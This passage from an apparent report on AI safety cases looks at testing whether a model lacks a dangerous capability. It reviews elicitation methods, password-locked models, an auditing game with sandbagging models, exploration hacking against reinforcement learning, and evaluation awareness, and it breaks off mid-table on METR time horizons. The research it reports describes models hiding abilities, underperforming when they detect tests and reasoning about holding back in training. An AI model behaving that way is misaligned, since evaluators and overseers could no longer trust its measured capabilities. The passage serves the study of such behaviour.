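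The software belonged to the unit that measured the rocket's position and motion. One part of it aligned the instruments before launch. On Ariane 4, this part kept running for a while after lift-off so that the launch team could restart the countdown quickly if it was halted late. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but its engineers kept it, apparently because they saw no reason to change software that worked.

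One value this part calculated depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. The program converted it into a format that could hold nothing larger than 32,767. The original programmers had protected some values against being too large, but not this one, because they had reasoned that it would stay well within the limit. On Ariane 4 it did. Ariane 5 followed a different path and built up horizontal speed about five times as fast. About 37 seconds after the main engine started, the value exceeded the limit and the unit shut down. The backup unit, which ran identical software, had failed the same way a moment earlier. The main computer then treated an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard over.

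Ariane 4's flights were good evidence that the software would work on Ariane 4. They were evidence about Ariane 5 only to the extent that the two rockets were alike in ways that affected the software, and nobody had established that they were. The specification for the unit that ran the software did not include Ariane 5's trajectory, and nobody tested the unit with that trajectory before the launch. In the larger flight simulations, engineers replaced the real unit with a computer model of its output, partly because they considered the unit already qualified. After the accident, the board's investigators ran the software with the real trajectory and reproduced the failure.

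The rule for wings would have required somebody to ask whether experience had shown the method to be reliable for cases like the new one. The board criticised a culture in which engineers assumed software was correct until proven faulty, and recommended the opposite assumption.

An AI developer takes the same risk by reusing an old test result after the software around the model has changed. Even if the model is the same, the new software can make it operate in a range that nobody checked.

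### Feynman on the Space Shuttle's record

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated, wrote an appendix to its report called *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. He pointed out that if the chance were one in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

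Before the *Challenger* disaster, the Shuttle had made 24 flights without a loss. With a one-in-100 chance of disaster per flight, it would have had about a 79% chance of completing those flights safely, so the record was little help in distinguishing between the two estimates. By the end of the programme, in 2011, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights.

Feynman mainly criticized how officials interpreted the earlier flights, rather than how few there had been. On several of them, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints. Because those flights had returned safely, officials accepted some erosion as a normal risk. On one flight, the gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three.

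Feynman thought this misused the term "safety factor". If engineers build a bridge to carry a certain load without damage, the safety factor is how much more it could carry. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The rings were not supposed to erode at all, and he called the erosion "a clue that something was wrong". Nobody understood what determined its depth, so nobody could say it would stop at a third the next time. He compared relying on the earlier flights to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

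His argument applies to records that count only passes and failures. The officials counted 24 successes, but some of those flights were evidence that the design was unsafe. Similarly, 50 failed attempts by an AI model are much less reassuring if the model reached the last step in ten of them. A developer that reports only the number of failures omits how far the model got, which is the evidence most relevant to its claim.

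### Rules for components that learn

DO-178C depends on engineers connecting each piece of code to a requirement, which they can't do for the parameters of a neural network. If a network learns to recognise a runway from photographs, no particular parameter corresponds to "must detect the runway in rain". EASA's proposed answer, quoted in Aviation Today (2021), is "learning assurance", which would shift the checks to the data and the training process. EASA described the main challenge as guaranteeing that a system trained on a sample of data will perform well enough on the data it receives in operation.

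EASA developed the idea in a concept paper, whose second issue came out in March 2024. The paper's use cases include a visual landing guidance system that the company Daedalean worked on with EASA. For a system like this, the developer first defines its operating conditions, such as runway types, weather and distance from the ground. The developer then has to show that the data cover those conditions, train the network, and check it on data not used in training. After converting the network to run on the aircraft's computer, the developer checks it again, because the conversion can change its behaviour.

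The limits that Butler and Finelli described still apply. If a network makes no mistakes on 30,000 independent test images, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is still about one in 10,000. A research project for EASA investigated how to do better. EASA says the project examined whether data are representative, what guarantees are possible that a model will generalise, and how robust models and training are. The US transport department's *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

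In a September paper for aviation authorities, EASA (2026) described AI assurance as evidence that a system performs its intended function safely "within its declared operational domain". It suggested asking every applicant what the boundaries of that domain are and what the system should not be used for. Both questions have fairly clear answers for a runway detector, which a passenger can't put to another use, but a general-purpose chatbot has no such clear boundaries. The 2024 concept paper lists ensuring the absence of "unintended behaviour" as one of its challenges. This is closer to what an inability argument needs, but the purpose is still to make a component do its job.

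These rules were not yet in force in late 2026. EASA published its first proposed regulations on AI in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work with them. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the public comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to the comments in September. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that can operate without a person present. It took comments on the draft until August.

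Industry is writing a more detailed standard through a joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body. The standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The committee opened a draft for comment in August 2025 and expected at the time to publish the final version in June 2026 (SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114, 2025). In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. The committee's target for its analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is June 2027.

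## Eliciting capabilities that ordinary tests miss

In a cautious test for an inability argument, evaluators give the model more help than any attacker would. They do this through elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools, larger computing budgets or further training to get the model to show the most it can do. A model that fails after thorough elicitation is much more likely to lack the capability than one that fails an ordinary test. But evaluators can rarely tell how much they have missed, and it is even harder to tell if the model might be underperforming on purpose.

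### How much a finished model can improve

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early estimate of how much people can improve a model after its initial training. They reviewed techniques such as giving a model a web browser or asking it to reason step by step. These techniques improve different skills, and ten extra points on a mathematics test are hard to compare with ten on a test of general knowledge. So they converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computing power for training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with computing power *C* does as well with the technique as a model trained with *C*′ does without it, then

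compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the published results they relied on often gave only a lower bound on the gain in performance. For example, researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training computing power more than 20-fold.

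Some techniques need no further training but make the model more expensive to run:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Running cost compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a few solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| Software that divides a task among copies of the model | More than 10 on a programming test | About 80 times |

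Most of the techniques in the review had a gain above 5. When a technique required fine-tuning, the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. GPT-4's training used an estimated $50 million of computing, so these shares would be $500,000 and $5,000. Many people who could never train such a model could therefore afford to improve one, if they had the necessary access.

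The estimates are rough, and Davidson and colleagues don't have high confidence in any one of them. Most techniques help only with certain tasks, so a gain of 20 on factual questions doesn't make a model as good overall as one trained with 20 times the computing power. Developers also now build step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models before release, so an evaluator's first score may already include some of these gains. But the review's main lesson for safety cases, that a model's score at release is a poor guide to the most anyone will ever get out of it, still seems right.

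### What each method corrects

The simplest reason a test understates a model's ability is that the prompt doesn't suit the model. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on one task, judging whether a transcript came from a test or from real use. Earlier researchers had chosen five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and put the same five to every model. Li and colleagues instead searched a pool of 20 questions for the best combination for each model, then checked it on transcripts they had not used in the search. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the fixed questions understated some models' ability by up to 0.08, but for GPT-5.4 they did about as well as the tailored ones. Giving every model the same prompt may favour the model it was written for.

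A model may also fail at a long task because it can't run the programs it writes or see the results, a problem any competent user could fix with tools and agent software. Agent software lets the model work in steps, act on a computer and read what happened. But a model may still use a tool badly. In *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), the open model Qwen3-14B answered biology questions more accurately after further training taught it to use a search tool better.

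A larger computing budget helps when the testers would otherwise have stopped the model while it was still making progress. Evaluators can check for this by running the test at several budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest one, it reflects the budget more than the model's capability. Evaluators can also use part of the budget to generate many answers and choose the best. In one technique that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, a second model rated 100 candidate solutions to each mathematics problem and submitted the one it rated highest. This improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold would have, but took about 200 times as much compute to run.

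Repeating a test makes it less likely that bad luck will hide a capability. Claude Mythos Preview's results on AISI's simulated corporate network suggest a success rate of 30%. If that is its true rate, a single attempt would fail 70% of the time, and three attempts would all fail 34% of the time.

A test can itself cause a model to refuse tasks, which lowers its measured performance. Ivanov quotes a finding about OpenAI's GPT-5 from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR planted labels in some tasks that suggested what kind of test they belonged to. GPT-5 was more likely to refuse a task when the label indicated a test of dangerous cyber capabilities, and it rarely mentioned the label in its final output. Evaluators can avoid this problem by testing a version of the model that has no refusal training or by training the refusals away.

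Removing refusals does not fix underperformance that has other causes. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, trained several models to stop refusing. Refusals fell almost to zero, but no model's test scores improved, because refusing had not caused the failures. Scores on most tasks got worse, so evaluators who use a refusal-free version should also give it some harmless tasks to check that it is as capable as the original.

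Fine-tuning on the task itself can correct a wider range of shortfalls, including an unfamiliar format or a poor default approach. Taylor and colleagues trained models on a single worked example of a test question. Two models that were not hiding capabilities each improved by 10 percentage points, one on difficult science questions and the other on reasoning problems. Part of such a gain may be new learning, but an attacker who could fine-tune the model would also get it.

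These methods address different causes of failure, so evaluators should combine them. A model that would succeed with its refusals removed and a large budget may still fail if evaluators make only one of those changes.

### How much effort is enough

Evaluators cannot try every prompt and tool, so they need a rule for when to stop. The usual rule is to match or exceed the resources of the people who might misuse the model. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, open for developers to sign since 2025, adopts a version of this rule. Signatories agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the relevant risk scenario. They also agree to match the tools and software they expect people to use with the model.

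Under this standard, a developer must specify which attackers its claim covers. If the claim covers only a lone amateur, a skilled team with a few weeks and a model that doesn't refuse requests can probably elicit more capability than the attacker could. If it covers a government with a large computing budget and years to work, no evaluator can match the attacker, so the developer has to exclude governments from the claim or defend it in some other way.

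Tests that match the tools attackers have today don't account for the better tools they will have next year. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", which means introducing safeguards at a capability level below the one considered dangerous. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 60% of a set of tasks. The evaluators think their elicitation may have missed up to 10 percentage points, and they expect better tools to add up to 15 more before the next test. The developer should then introduce safeguards at 35%. A model that scored 40% would need them, even though its score was well below the dangerous level.

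The EU code also calls for a safety margin that allows for both shortfalls in elicitation and later improvements. Choosing the numbers is difficult. A developer could base the allowance for later improvements on how much its earlier models' scores rose after release. The allowance for elicitation shortfalls is harder to estimate because evaluators don't normally know what they missed, and a margin that nobody can justify deserves the objection Feynman made to the Shuttle's "safety factor".

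### Models with a known hidden ability

Evaluators can find out what elicitation misses by testing it on models with a known but hidden ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do well at a task only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the ability without the password, and measured how much each method missed by comparing the resulting score with the model's score when given the password. They count a model as having a capability only if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, so a prompt for translating French words can't include a French dictionary.

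The tasks included programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining faults in code. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the models on good demonstrations, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Training on one subject usually recovered performance on another, as long as the password had covered both. Fine-tuning on reference explanations of faults in code never brought the models up to the level they reached on that task with the password.

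The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the quantity. When a weaker model that made many mistakes wrote the demonstrations, the locked model outperformed that model but often stayed far below its own true level, however many examples it saw. This seriously limits tests of frontier models, since a model might be better at a dangerous task than anyone who could write demonstrations for it. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and say their result weakens the conclusions people can draw from such tests.

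Evaluators who have no demonstrations but can recognise a good answer can use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and training reinforces the successful ones. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and fault-finding. It did worse in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak one, because there were almost no correct solutions to reinforce.

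*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) later reached a similar ranking. According to Jang and colleagues, it tested several methods, including solved examples in the prompt and training against refusals, on password-locked models and found that methods based on fine-tuning generally worked best.

### An audit with two underperforming models

Recovering a hidden ability is easier when evaluators already know that the model has one, which they don't in a real test. A model may underperform because it is pursuing its own goal, or because its developer tried and failed to remove a dangerous skill. A dishonest developer might also train it to fail auditors' tests, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions.

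Taylor and colleagues at AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI ran a game between two teams. The red team prepared five models and trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to underperform under certain conditions. The other three were benign, although the red team gave two of them odd habits that might look suspicious, such as switching between languages. The blue team, of three or four people, had to estimate the probability that each model was underperforming. To win, it had to give at least 90% to both underperforming models and at most 50% to each benign one, with evidence that a referee could follow.

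In the first phase, the blue team had 160 hours of work to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's estimate, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
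| Baobab | Benign, with odd habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, with odd habits | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it recommended deploying only Cedar. It was also suspicious of Yew, a copy of a weaker model the team already knew to be benign, with extra parameters that did nothing. Taylor and colleagues think the team exaggerated some of its estimates to improve its chances under the rules, so the percentages may not reflect what its members believed.

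The team looked for prompts that raised a model's score by a surprising amount. This method misled them most, because benign models often improved as much as the underperforming ones, sometimes in response to irrelevant text. A detector for signs of deception in the models' internal activity correctly singled out Cedar, but it also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives, and the team did not trust it enough to act on the result.

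Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration worked much better. It raised Cedar's scores above those Cedar achieved with its password, and convinced the team that Cedar had been underperforming. The team didn't have time to train Oak on the hacking challenges. When Taylor and colleagues did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, compared with only 13 with its password. The size of the improvement was therefore a poor measure of how much Oak had been underperforming.

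Training on one task did not always help with another. Cedar improved by 17 percentage points on the hacking challenges after training on a single science question, but training Oak on other tasks didn't raise its hacking score. A developer therefore can't assume that training a model on harmless problems will reveal what it can do on dangerous ones.

The false alarms matter less for an inability argument than they did in the game. The blue team had to explain why a score rose after training, which was difficult because benign models sometimes improved too. A developer trying to show inability needs only the highest score the model can reach. If fine-tuning takes the model past the dangerous level, the argument fails whether the model was hiding its ability or was just badly prompted. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, developers fine-tune models on the tested tasks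 to remove any underperformance rather than rely on detecting it.

### Models that resist training

Reinforcement learning could also fail if a model deliberately avoided good attempts, because there would be nothing to reinforce. Jang and colleagues call this exploration hacking. To test whether it could work, they trained versions of Qwen3-14B to underperform on certain tasks, in some experiments only when a prompt contained signs of a safety test. They then tried to recover the ability with reinforcement learning.

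On programming problems, one such model passed about 65% of the checks under normal conditions and about 20% when there were signs of a test. Reinforcement learning doubled or tripled the lower score if the researchers had trained the model only lightly to underperform, but barely changed it after heavier training. On biology questions, a model's accuracy under test conditions fell during reinforcement learning, even though the training rewarded correct answers.

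Greenblatt and colleagues had mostly succeeded with reinforcement learning two years earlier. Their models imitated a weaker model that still sometimes answered correctly, while these models followed a deliberate strategy for doing badly. A flat training curve is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, unless evaluators have independent reason to think it was trying to do well.

Fine-tuning on good examples again recovered what reinforcement learning could not. It took about 100 training steps for the programming model and 10 for the biology model, whose accuracy under test conditions rose from 80% to 98%. The programming examples came from a smaller Qwen model, and the researchers kept only its high-scoring answers. This suggests that evaluators don't always need a stronger model to write the examples, provided they can pick out the correct ones. This method wouldn't help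 with a task that the weaker model never gets right.

Jang and colleagues had to train their models to behave in this way. They also examined current frontier models without such training, and some of these reasoned explicitly about holding back during training when they had enough information about their situation. These models could work out a strategy but had little tendency to carry it out. That is reassuring about today's models, but only as long as their propensities don't change.

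### Looking for signs of underperformance

Some researchers have looked for signs of underperformance, such as scores far below chance. A model that knows nothing should get about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so one that scores far lower must know many of the answers in order to avoid them. Psychologists use the same reasoning to identify people who fake an impairment. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that when researchers told small language models to do badly, the models tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. A model can therefore underperform without scoring far below 25%, so a score close to 25% doesn't show that it is ignorant.

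Another method is to add random noise to a model's parameters. This normally makes a model worse, so an improvement suggests that the noise has disrupted something that was suppressing its performance. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, 2025) reports that noise restored the full performance of Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters, when it was underperforming without being told to. The effect was much weaker in the experiments that Taylor and colleagues ran after their game. The best noise level raised scores by an average of 9% on tasks where a model was underperforming and 4% on tasks where it was not, and the results varied a lot. An improvement under noise is a good reason to investigate further, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that a model is not underperforming.

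*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a way to measure a model's propensity to sandbag. Researchers give a model a goal and tell it that a high score on dangerous-capability tests would stop it from pursuing that goal, so it should secretly do badly on them. They first record which questions the model answers correctly in an ordinary test, then present only those questions as a test of dangerous capabilities. A large fall in the score is hard to explain by inability, although some fall is likely because the model may have guessed some answers correctly the first time. The method shows what a model might do under such instructions, but doesn't establish that it sandbagged on any real test.

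Tests that require working code might be harder to sandbag than multiple-choice tests. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that some models wrote in their reasoning that they intended to underperform, yet still produced correct code. Training a model to underperform seems to remove this advantage, since Jang and colleagues' programming models wrote code that ran without errors but gave wrong results.

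Other researchers are looking for the cause of sandbagging inside the model. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) studies three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which the researchers made to sandbag in four ways. It proposes that early layers represent an intention to underperform and that a later layer acts on it. If this holds for larger models, evaluators might be able to remove the underperformance without teaching the model anything about the task.

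### Whether models recognise a test

A model that did badly only on tests would first have to recognise them, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Some of the best current evidence about it comes from the transcripts that Li and colleagues used to compare prompts. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, and the scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

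These scores depend partly on the choice of transcripts. Among the real transcripts, the model that wrote the replies accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings, and Li and colleagues had to correct for it. The scores also measure what models can do when asked directly, not how often they consider the question unprompted.

Models sometimes mention unprompted that they might be in a test. Li and colleagues cite a report by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of some runs. They also cite Anthropic's finding that, during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate at which it mentioned being in a test rose from 20% to 80%. These figures are lower bounds, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could detect awareness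 in the internal activity of every model they examined. In the Olmo models, whose developer has published versions from each stage of training, this awareness was already present after the initial training, and fine-tuning strengthened it. Developers may therefore find it hard to avoid creating it.

A model that recognises a test may not sandbag on it. O'Brien says in *Evaluation Awareness* that some frontier models reason about how to respond strategically when they detect a test. METR's result with GPT-5 shows that a label can change a model's behaviour, but testers can at least see a refusal. Hidden underperformance would be a bigger problem for an inability argument, and the clearest demonstrations of it come from models that researchers trained or instructed to underperform.

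A model would be less able to hide an ability if it sometimes failed to recognise that it was being tested. Suppose it recognised 95% of test attempts and tried its best on the rest. In 50 attempts, it would try its best two or three times on average, which might be enough to reveal a fairly reliable skill. But this holds only if the model judges each attempt separately. If all 50 take place in the same obviously artificial network, it will probably recognise either all of them or none.

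Evaluators can make their tests look more like real use, or try to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that adjusting the internal activity of a small Llama model made it worse at telling tests from real use, but also slightly reduced its accuracy on general tasks. That side effect could hide some of the ability a capability test is meant to measure, so evaluators should compare scores with and without the adjustment.

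### What a failed elicitation supports

Suppose the developer whose model failed 50 times to break into a practice network repeats the test more carefully. It uses a refusal-free version of the model with good agent software, and raises the computing budget until further increases no longer help. It also fine-tunes the model on correct solutions to similar break-ins, and confirms that the same methods bring out the skill in another model known to have it. The model still fails all 50 attempts.

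The count alone gives the same upper bound as before, a success rate of about 5.8% per attempt. But the bound now applies to the model with the best help the evaluators could provide, so it covers a much more capable attacker than the first test did. If the model also never got past the early steps, the developer has good grounds to claim that people with similar resources and access are unlikely to succeed with today's tools. The result doesn't cover attackers who can make thousands of attempts or who will have better tools than the safety margin allows for.

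In the studies of hidden abilities, the developer can rely more on the failures than on the successes. Training against refusals failed on both Cedar and Oak, and prompts were unreliable. Since these methods can miss an ability that researchers deliberately put in a model, they could also miss one that arose by itself, and no safety case should depend on them alone. The successes of fine-tuning transfer less easily, because models that researchers have locked may be easier to unlock than real ones. On a simple task, Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. They also note that their locked models were specially trained in the hidden skill, which may have made it easier to elicit than a natural ability. A model that sandbagged for reasons of its own might also adapt to the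 evaluators' methods.

In other respects the locked models may have been unusually hard to catch. Cedar and Oak had learned to underperform directly, so they didn't have to reason about it in text that an evaluator could read, as a real model might have to. Taylor and colleagues also caution that they tested only ten models, including those from a practice game, against a single blue team. Both underperforming models in the final game came from the same original model, Llama 3.3 70B.

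For ordinary models, the more common danger is probably that evaluators choose a poor prompt or stop too soon, and fine-tuning on the task also helps with those problems. But fine-tuning needs correct examples, which evaluators may not have for the hardest and most dangerous tasks. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) concerns a related case, in which a model holds back on safety work such as searching code for weaknesses. Nobody has a complete list of the weaknesses, so a human or a less capable model usually judges the work. If the model being tested leaves out the weaknesses that are hardest to find, the reviewer may not notice.

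## Measuring a capability by varying task difficulty

Most of the tests described so far count how often a model succeeds on a fixed set of tasks. Evaluators can learn more by making the tasks steadily harder and recording how the success rate falls. They may then be able to predict results on tasks they never ran, including tasks too dangerous to run. These predictions are most reliable where the model succeeds about half the time and least reliable at the very low success rates that an inability argument depends on.

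### A curve instead of a score

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, start from the idea that a capability is a disposition, like fragility. People measure fragility by finding the force at which an object breaks. Similarly, Voudouris and colleagues argue, evaluators should measure mathematical capability by finding how a model's success changes as the problems get harder. They write a capability as a function:

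*p*(*v* | *π*, *θ*)

*v* is the behaviour of interest, such as giving a correct answer. *π* is the features of the situation that affect it, such as the number of steps in the problem, and *θ* is the system's properties, which evaluators can't observe directly. The expression gives the probability that the system shows the behaviour in that situation. Evaluators keep the system the same, vary *π*, and plot the probability. The capability is the resulting curve, which an average score can't represent.

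The same formula describes a propensity if *π* stands for incentives instead of demands. Evaluators might vary how well the user justifies a request or whether the model has evidence that someone is monitoring it.

Voudouris and colleagues set out four steps, which they illustrate with arithmetic:

1. Define the system. It could be the model alone or the model with its filters and tools.
2. Hypothesise what makes the tasks hard. For arithmetic, this might be the number of steps, the number of digits and how much carrying the sums involve.
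3. Measure those features before the test and independently of any model's results. Otherwise "hard" would only mean "whatever this model gets wrong".
4. Map the curve by giving the model many problems at each level of difficulty, several times each.

The curve might show that the success rate falls slowly as the numbers get longer but drops sharply beyond a certain number of steps. Evaluators can find this out without knowing what happens inside the model when it fails.

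Varying task difficulty strengthens an inability argument by letting developers measure the safety margin. If a model almost never completes tasks of more than eight steps, and the harmful task takes 30, the margin is 22 steps. The developer whose model failed 50 times at one practice network cannot calculate such a margin from those failures.

### A temperature of 62.5%

Suppose a model scores 62.5% on MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems. Voudouris and colleagues compare this score to trying to measure the temperature of a cup of tea without any theory of heat. The experimenters dip eight things into the tea, including marked glass tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and their own hands. They record whether each liquid passes the mark on its tube, whether the chocolate melts and whether anyone flinches. Five of the eight respond, so the experimenters report the tea's temperature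 as 62.5%.

The number is somewhat informative, since hotter tea would get more responses. But it depends on which objects were chosen, and nobody could use it to predict what the tea would do to a ninth object. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of a real score. DeepSeek-R1 got 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition, but that score is little help in predicting whether it would solve a particular problem from the competition, even one known to be very easy.

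Voudouris and colleagues are just as critical of red teaming, because it samples a few situations that people happened to think of. This seems too harsh for inability arguments. A red team that gets a model to do the harmful task has refuted the developer's claim that the model can't do it, even if the team hasn't measured the model's capability.

### When difficulty comes only from the scores

A more sophisticated approach, item response theory, comes from educational testing. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each system an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *b*:

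chance of success = exp(*θ* − *b*) / (1 + exp(*θ* − *b*))

A system whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing it, and one whose ability is two units higher has an 88% chance. Researchers estimate the abilities and difficulties together from a table of which systems passed which questions.

Voudouris and colleagues object to using this method when the table of results is the only evidence. A question then counts as hard because many systems failed it, and a system counts as able because it passed questions that others failed. Two questions can have the same difficulty for different reasons. The method also doesn't show how to write a new question of a given difficulty, so a developer can't use it to estimate the difficulty of a dangerous task that no system has attempted.

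They also object that the estimates shift when researchers add or remove other systems, although one system's capability can't depend on which others took the test. This objection is weaker if the Rasch model fits the data well, because changing the group then mostly moves the zero point and leaves the differences between systems unchanged. But the fit is doubtful for AI systems, which are few and tend to fail in similar ways.

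Neither objection rules out item response theory altogether. Psychologists who study memory can use a theory of memory to predict which tasks will be harder, then use an item response model to refine the measurement. Evaluators of AI models mostly lack a comparable theory.

### Rating the demands of a task

Zhou and colleagues tried to measure difficulty independently. They wrote 18 scales, each for a different demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a scientific field or understanding what other people believe. A task's rating on each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away may rate 4 for understanding what other people believe and 0 for quantitative reasoning. They used a language model to rate 16,108 questions from existing tests, and its ratings agreed well with people's.

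The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models and worked out each one's ability on each scale. A model's ability profile doesn't depend on how the other models did. In their simplified example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 faces a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that the system will fail because its second ability is 2 and the task requires 4. They couldn't identify that reason from an average score.

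Some scales separate a task's real difficulty from other things that affect the score. A model that must get ten easy additions all right will fail more often than one given a single addition, but the longer exercise demands no more mathematical skill. On the other hand, a multiple-choice format makes the answer easier to guess, and a model may answer a familiar question from memory.

The ratings predicted success on individual questions better than the other methods Zhou and colleagues tried, especially on new kinds of task. This supports the idea that evaluators can measure a task's demands in advance. But the predictions could still be far too imprecise to distinguish a 1% chance of success from a 0.1% chance.

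### Predicting harmful tasks from harmless ones

Evaluators should not test whether a model can design a working virus by asking it to design one. Voudouris and colleagues suggest testing the model on harmless tasks with the same demands and extrapolating from the results. They compare this to estimating a material's strength without loading it until it breaks.

Suppose a cyberattack takes 30 steps, each depending on the one before. On harmless server maintenance, the model completes 50% of five-step tasks and 25% of ten-step tasks. If every five extra steps halve its success rate, it would complete a 30-step task about 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶). This is a good estimate of its chances in the attack only if several assumptions hold.

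This argument holds only if the success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer. A model that notices and corrects its own mistakes may lose little from extra steps, so its success rate could level off at 20%. The developer can check this by writing harmless tasks with 30 steps, and then has to extrapolate only from one subject to another, not also to longer tasks.

The estimate depends on maintenance and the attack being hard for the same reasons. If the attack also requires rare knowledge, the estimate will be too high, which errs on the side of safety. If the model has seen many similar attacks in its training data, the estimate may be far too low.

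Finally, the method requires the model to do its best on the harmless tasks. A model has little reason to refuse maintenance work, which is an advantage of the method. Oak, one of the models in the auditing game, underperformed only on hacking challenges, so tests of related harmless skills might have shown what it could do. The method would have been less useful for Cedar, which underperformed on many kinds of task.

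Voudouris and colleagues say "the primary scientific challenge" is finding demands that harmless and dangerous tasks share. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows which features of cybersecurity tasks make them hard for AI models. Like calculations of a wing's strength, the method needs a record of correct predictions before anyone should rely on it. Developers could start building that record in cybersecurity, where they can safely check their predictions on practice networks. They would have far fewer chances to check predictions in biology.

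### METR's time horizon

The best-known measurement of this kind is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It rates tasks on a single demand, the time a skilled person needs to complete them. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which its success rate is 50%. The model usually works much faster than a person.

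METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to do the tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It uses estimates where it has no reliable times. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. This largely follows the four steps, since METR chooses the demand in advance and measures it on people instead of inferring it from the models' failures.

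The curve is logistic in the logarithm of time. If *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* describes how steeply success falls, then

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Rearranging gives the length of task at which the model succeeds with any chosen probability *p*:

*t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

On its older set of tasks, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at 4 hours 49 minutes. The model's 80% horizon was 27 minutes. These two points determine the whole curve and give a *β* of about 0.585:

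| Chance of success | Length of task on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 80% | 27 minutes |
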